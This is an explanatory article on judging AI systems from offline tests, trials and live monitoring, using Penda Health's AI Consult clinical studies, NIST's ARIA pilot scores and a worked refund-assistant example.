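By the end of a staged release, the shop has offline scores, trial results and live records, which may support different decisions. Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, has faced this problem with AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' decisions. Penda and outside researchers have tested the tool four times since 2024, answering a different question each time.

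### Good advice that clinicians ignored

Penda introduced the first version of AI Consult in February 2024. When a clinician clicked a button, a language model commented on the visit record. Penda's quality team then audited 100 randomly chosen cases, rating the model's responses from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that 64 responses scored 5, 21 scored 4 and 14 scored 3. The remaining case had too little documentation to judge.

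*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and less reassuring review. Trained physicians read 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). At that rate, the chance of finding none in Penda's 99 usable cases would have been about one in 3,000, so luck can't explain the difference. The two sets of reviewers probably had different standards, though the cases may also have differed. In the larger review, the physicians also judged that the management advice followed local guidelines in 99% of cases, so a check against those guidelines would have missed most of the harmful recommendations.

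Usage data also showed that clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. A better model wouldn't have fixed that, so Penda redesigned the tool to run in the background. It now checks the record whenever the clinician leaves an important field, such as the diagnosis. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell means there is advice the clinician can choose to read, and a red pop-up means the clinician must acknowledge the warning before continuing.

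Penda had considered running the check only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. Testing showed that by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Another fault appeared only in live use, when many clinicians used the tool at once and it became so slow that advice arrived too late. Penda's staff discovered this by watching clinicians work, and engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

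### Fewer errors in the records

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran in shadow mode, so Penda could count the alerts they would have seen. Korom and colleagues put the total at 39,849 visits, although the two groups they list add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rated the records too. These are the reductions in errors from 1 March, after a month for clinicians to get used to the tool:

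| Type of error | Rated by physicians | Rated by GPT-4.1 | Rated by o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient history and examination | 32% | 47% | 46% |
| Choice of medical tests | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Treatment | 13% | 22% | 19% |

The AI graders mostly found larger gains than the physicians did. Korom and colleagues suggest a possible reason is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people work towards it. AI Consult uses a language model to flag what clinicians' records lack, so the records may improve most in ways that another language model scores highly.

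The AI graders agreed with individual physicians slightly more often than the physicians agreed with one another, but they could still be biased. The physicians' ratings imply treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. If a grader agreed with the physicians except that it wrongly marked one in 20 of the visits with the tool as free of treatment errors, the rate with the tool would appear to be 44% instead of 49%. The tool would then appear to reduce errors by about 22% instead of 13%, which matches the reduction in GPT-4.1's ratings.

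The physicians' ratings also have a weakness, because they were based on written records rather than on the care itself. A clinician who examined a child properly but didn't record the examination would count as having made an error. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be better note-taking.

How Penda introduced the tool also mattered. During the first month, when clinicians had training but little further support, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, with an interval that included zero. Penda then started coaching clinicians and showing them how often they left red alerts unresolved. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, but stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. An offline test of the language model couldn't have predicted the effect of coaching.

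The data on patients were weaker. In a follow-up call eight days after the visit, which only about 39% of patients answered, 3.8% of the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group. That difference could easily be chance. A clinic that used visits elsewhere as its measure of bad care would also have rewarded inappropriate prescribing. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

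OpenAI supplied the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis, which is one reason to want an independent trial.

### A trial that measured patients' recovery

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the trial, which ran at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Clinicians and patients (or their guardians) gave written consent, whereas in the earlier study an ethics committee had accepted Penda's general consent form.

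The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. Researchers phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who didn't know which group a patient was in decided which cases counted as failures.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of non-failures, so

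raw odds ratio = (102 / 4,591) / (94 / 4,560) ≈ 1.08

A ratio above 1 means that failure was more common with AI. In the raw figures, failure was slightly more common with AI Consult, but the trial's main analysis, which adjusted for clinic and clinician, estimated lower odds of failure with it (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The likeliest reason is that the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, this imbalance distorts the raw comparison, as the mix of simple and difficult cases did in the shop's complaint records. It can even reverse the result, as an invented example with two clinics shows:

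| Treatment failures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 90 of 4,500 (2.0%) | 108 of 4,500 (2.4%) |

AI cuts failures by a fifth at each clinic but appears to raise them overall, because most patients in the AI group attended the clinic with sicker patients. The adjusted analysis avoids this mistake by letting the underlying failure rate differ between clinics and between clinicians. Agweyu and colleagues don't discuss the trial's reversal, so this explanation of it is an inference from the patient numbers.

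The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it doesn't prove a benefit. The whole trial had 196 failures, fewer than two per clinician, so the adjustment is based on very little data. The interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase. The estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but they aren't independent, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

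The evidence on the quality of records was much clearer. Physicians reviewed 2,000 records, and records from the AI group had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for each of diagnosis, completeness and treatment plan. The reviewers linked none of the trial's 33 hospital admissions and deaths to AI Consult, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

### Why better treatment plans may barely change the outcome

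In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says better decisions may have little visible effect on outcomes because many primary-care patients have illnesses that clear up without much treatment.

Suppose clinicians' errors cause a quarter of treatment failures, and AI Consult prevents 13% of those. The failure rate would then fall from 2.0% to

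2.0% × (1 − 0.25 × 0.13) ≈ 1.94%

By the formula for A/B tests, a trial would need more than 700,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect. The actual trial was designed to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a real but modest benefit.

Hospital admissions and deaths matter more but are rarer still. They affected 0.4% of patients without AI Consult and 0.3% of those with it. To detect a true difference of that size,

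n ≈ 16 × 0.0035 × 0.9965 / 0.001² ≈ 56,000 per group

or about 112,000 patients in total, before allowing for the design effect. Agweyu and colleagues also cite a figure of more than 100,000 for modest differences in rare events. The organisers decided not to extend the trial.

On this evidence, Penda can claim that AI Consult improves records and treatment plans, at a model cost of about four cents per patient, but not yet that patients recover more often. The trial tested GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and a newer one might give better advice. But that advice would still have to change what clinicians do, and most patients would recover without it.

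### Merging three tests into one score

NIST's ARIA pilot instead combined several kinds of evidence into a single number. Five organisations submitted seven AI applications, according to a November 2025 report by Amironesei and colleagues. The applications went through model testing with fixed prompts, red teaming (in which people try to make an application break its rules) and field testing in realistic settings.

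Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain how NIST scored three of the applications. Each score runs from 0 to 10, and a higher score means a greater risk that the application won't do its job reliably. The calculation has four steps:

1. Average the answers to each question about the conversations.
2. Average the questions, separately for trained annotators and for the people who used the application. (For field testers' own answers, NIST uses the median.)
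3. Average those two results to get one score for each kind of testing. Model testing has only annotators, so their score stands alone.
4. Take the highest of the three scores as the overall risk.

A meal planner scored 6.30 in model testing, 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field testing. Higher scores are worse, and the overall score is the highest of the three, so the meal planner's was 6.30. An application that answers questions about television series without giving away the plot scored 2.29, 3.55 and 4.29 on the same tests, for an overall score of 4.29. Model testing gave the meal planner its worst result and the television application its best.

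Taking the highest score prevents two good results from hiding a bad one, but it also discards information. The meal planner's overall score would still be 6.30 if its field score had been 6.29 instead of 2.80. The averages behind the individual scores can also hide problems. A travel planner's low score of 0.72 in model testing was the average of 0, 0, 0, 0.62 and 3.00, and the 3.00 was for breaking rules about what the application may tell people.

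Merging also hides differences in what each test measured. Field scores include users' opinions, whereas model-testing scores don't, and annotators answered two extra questions about the field tests. The published details allow a fairer comparison:

| What the score includes | Meal planner: model testing | Meal planner: field testing | TV application: model testing | TV application: field testing |
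|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 6.30 | 2.80 | 2.29 | 4.29 |
| Annotators only | 6.30 | 3.56 | 2.29 | 3.58 |
| Annotators, on the five questions common to both tests | 6.30 | 2.84 | 2.29 | 2.88 |

Most of the television application's gap disappears when the same kind of person answers the same questions. Its higher field score came largely from users, who said it hadn't revealed spoilers but found it unhelpful and incomplete. The meal planner's gap remains, so that gap needs another explanation.

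Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the meal planner may perform poorly on single automated prompts, or the test prompts may have been unlike real requests. The first can't fully explain the difference, because annotators also gave the field conversations much lower risk scores. The third is plausible because field testers planned meals of their own choice, while the eight prompts that NIST (2025) lists for the meal planner are nearly all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with complications such as a nut allergy or coeliac disease.

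The pilot is too small to show which of these explanations is right. It had 19 field testers, and the scores come with no measure of uncertainty. NIST chose which questions counted towards the score after the testing had finished, and it warns against comparing the applications because each did a different task. The pilot also included no monitoring of a released product. Its detailed results are more useful than its totals because a developer can trace a bad score to the question that caused it.

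### Starting from the claims

The shop needs to know whether the claims behind its release are true, not how the system scores overall. One false claim can be enough to stop the release. NIST has moved in a similar direction with TEVV-Athlon, a draft framework from August 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method in which organisations design tests around their own objectives.

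The shop first writes down every claim it depends on before releasing the version of its assistant that pays refunds of up to $40 without an employee's approval. Each claim must be specific enough that it could prove false. The shop then matches each claim to the kind of evidence that can test it. Offline tests suit claims about what the assistant does with a given request, and trials suit claims about what people do with the assistant. Claims about rare events, fraud or slow changes need monitoring.

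Before each stage, someone locks in a forecast to compare with the result, as OpenAI does in Deployment Simulation. The shop's finished table might look like this, with invented results:

| Claim | Evidence | Forecast | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It pays the right amount in at least 98% of cases | Offline test, then the 5% stage | 1% wrong, give or take 0.7 points | 16 wrong in 1,000 (1.6%) | Fix the fault behind nine of them |
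| It never pays the wrong person | Offline attacks, then a check of every live payment | None | None in 1,000, so the rate could still be 0.3% | Keep the daily spending cap |
| Customers know they can ask for a person | Trial with 300 volunteers | 90% know | 71% know | Rewrite the notice and test it on new volunteers |
| Employees can take over a conversation quickly | Trial with 40 employees | Two minutes | Six minutes | Add a summary of the conversation and repeat the trial |
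| Complaints rise by less than half a percentage point | A/B test in the 50% stage | No change | 2.1% against 2.0%, an interval of −0.1 to +0.3 points | Accept the claim |
| Fraud costs less than $2,000 a month | Monitoring after full release | $1,200 | Not yet known | Keep the $40 limit and review it monthly |

The shop shouldn't average these rows, because a low complaint rate doesn't help customers who don't know they can ask for a person. Where the shop can't get the evidence before release, as with fraud, it needs a limit on the damage if the claim is false.

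Forecasts also show how much weight an offline test deserves. If the shop's earlier forecasts of about 1% typically missed by 0.7 percentage points, such a forecast is worth roughly as much as

0.01 × 0.99 / 0.007² ≈ 200 live cases

The shop can treat the offline result as 200 cases with two wrong refunds and add the live result:

combined error rate = (2 + 16) / (200 + 1,000) = 1.5%

Live evidence counts most here because there is plenty of it. For very rare harms, offline tests that attack the system are still more informative. This calculation works only if both figures estimate the same thing, such as wrong refunds among ordinary customers. If forecasts become less accurate, the offline test should count for less.

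A wrong forecast can also reveal a false assumption. The engineers expected a handover to take two minutes because they assumed that employees would continue from the last message, but in the trial, employees reread the whole conversation first.

### Turning a live failure into an offline test

Nine of the 16 wrong refunds involved orders that had arrived in two parcels. The engineers remove the customers' personal details from those nine conversations and write down the correct refund for each. They run the current version of the assistant on these conversations. If it passes, the test has failed to reproduce the fault, perhaps because the test lacks the delivery record that confused the assistant.

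Next, they write 30 variations with different products, dates and wording. They use half while fixing the fault and keep the other half hidden for the final check. A version that passes the hidden cases goes back to a small group of customers.

The engineers should also ask why the original test missed the fault. If the shop began splitting deliveries only last month, a sample of last quarter's requests couldn't have included any split deliveries. In that case, they should draw new cases every month, which may also catch other recent changes. The nine failures go into the regression suite, not the representative sample.

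### When the results disagree

Some disagreements are only noise. If three of the shop's 300 volunteers (1.0%) and 16 of 1,000 random customers (1.6%) received a wrong refund, the difference of 0.6 percentage points is smaller than its standard error of about 0.7, so it doesn't need an explanation yet.

If the difference is too large to be due to chance, the shop should check whether the two results measure the same thing by comparing the version of the assistant, the people, the dates, the questions and the graders. The ARIA scores for the television application differed mainly because of who answered and what NIST asked them. Penda's results don't conflict either, since the records can contain fewer errors even if the effect on recovery is unclear.

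When a real conflict remains, the shop can check each step between the assistant's output and the final outcome to find the one that fails. In Penda's trial, the steps were whether the advice was right, whether clinicians followed it and whether patients then did better. Reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice entirely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians fully followed it in only 195 cases and partly followed it in 573. The reviewers considered clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice justified in just 28% of cases. Penda would therefore probably gain more from finding out why clinicians often don't fully follow the advice than from improving it, though it should still investigate the 42 alerts with unsafe or inappropriate advice.

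Individual cases can help locate faults that don't show up in averages. During the first month of Penda's 2025 rollout, AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen for an infant with fever and low oxygen. The infant died. Korom and colleagues explain that red alerts weren't reliably visible at the time, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. An offline test of the advice would have counted this case as a success. Penda needed to test whether the alert appeared on the clinician's screen to catch the fault.

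A credible sign of serious harm should outweigh a good average result. A sign is credible if it is specific enough to investigate and comes from someone in a position to notice, such as a customer with a screenshot or an experienced tester. It doesn't have to be statistically significant, because more people would be harmed while the evidence accumulated. OpenAI released its GPT-4o update on the strength of good metrics, even though some testers were uneasy about it.

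This rule only requires the shop to pause and investigate, not to accept the report as true. Every large product attracts alarming stories, and a company that believed them all would never release anything. During the pause, the shop stops adding customers, tries to reproduce the problem and searches the logs for similar cases. If the harm is severe and still possible, it also switches off the feature responsible. It resumes once it has fixed the cause or has good evidence that the assistant didn't cause the problem.

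Someone has to investigate safety reports before drawing conclusions, because the counts alone can mislead. At Penda, staff filed seven reports about patients in the AI group and five about patients in the comparison group. Reviewers read all 12 and found none in which AI Consult's advice had created a new risk. In three of the comparison group's cases, including a death, the hidden alerts might have prevented the lapse if the clinician had seen and followed them.

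### Matching the effort to the risk

One objection is that all this takes too long. *Nature Medicine* accepted the paper on Penda's trial almost 11 months after the last patient enrolled, and by then much stronger models were available. A small company can't run a trial for every new model, and while it gathers evidence, its customers go without an assistant that might help them.

The best reply is to scale the effort to the risk. A test is worth running if

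chance of a fault × chance that the test catches it × cost of the harm prevented > cost of the test

Suppose the trials with volunteers and employees cost $15,000 in total. If the shop estimates a 20% chance of a fault that would cost $200,000, and expects the trials to catch half of such faults, the expected saving is 0.2 × 0.5 × $200,000 = $20,000, so the trials are worth running. For a reworded greeting with a 1% chance of a $10,000 problem, the expected saving is only $50, too little to justify them. The estimate of harm should include customers' losses as well as the shop's, or the shop will tend to test too little. These inputs are guesses, and the formula is a poor guide when the harm is a death or a ruined life. In those cases, the shop should set a minimum standard of evidence and keep to it whatever the cost.

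The claims table also saves work because a change affects only some rows. If the supplier replaces the model, the shop immediately reruns the tests of refund amounts and wrong payments. It can keep the evidence that customers understand the notice, as long as the notice is still accurate. Claims about employees stay valid longer but not indefinitely, since people may check less carefully once a better model makes fewer mistakes. A short trial with a few employees can show whether that has happened.

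If the shop can't get the evidence for a claim, it can change the product so that the release no longer depends on that claim. For example, if an employee approves every refund, the shop needs to show that employees still read what they approve, but not that the assistant can safely pay customers alone.
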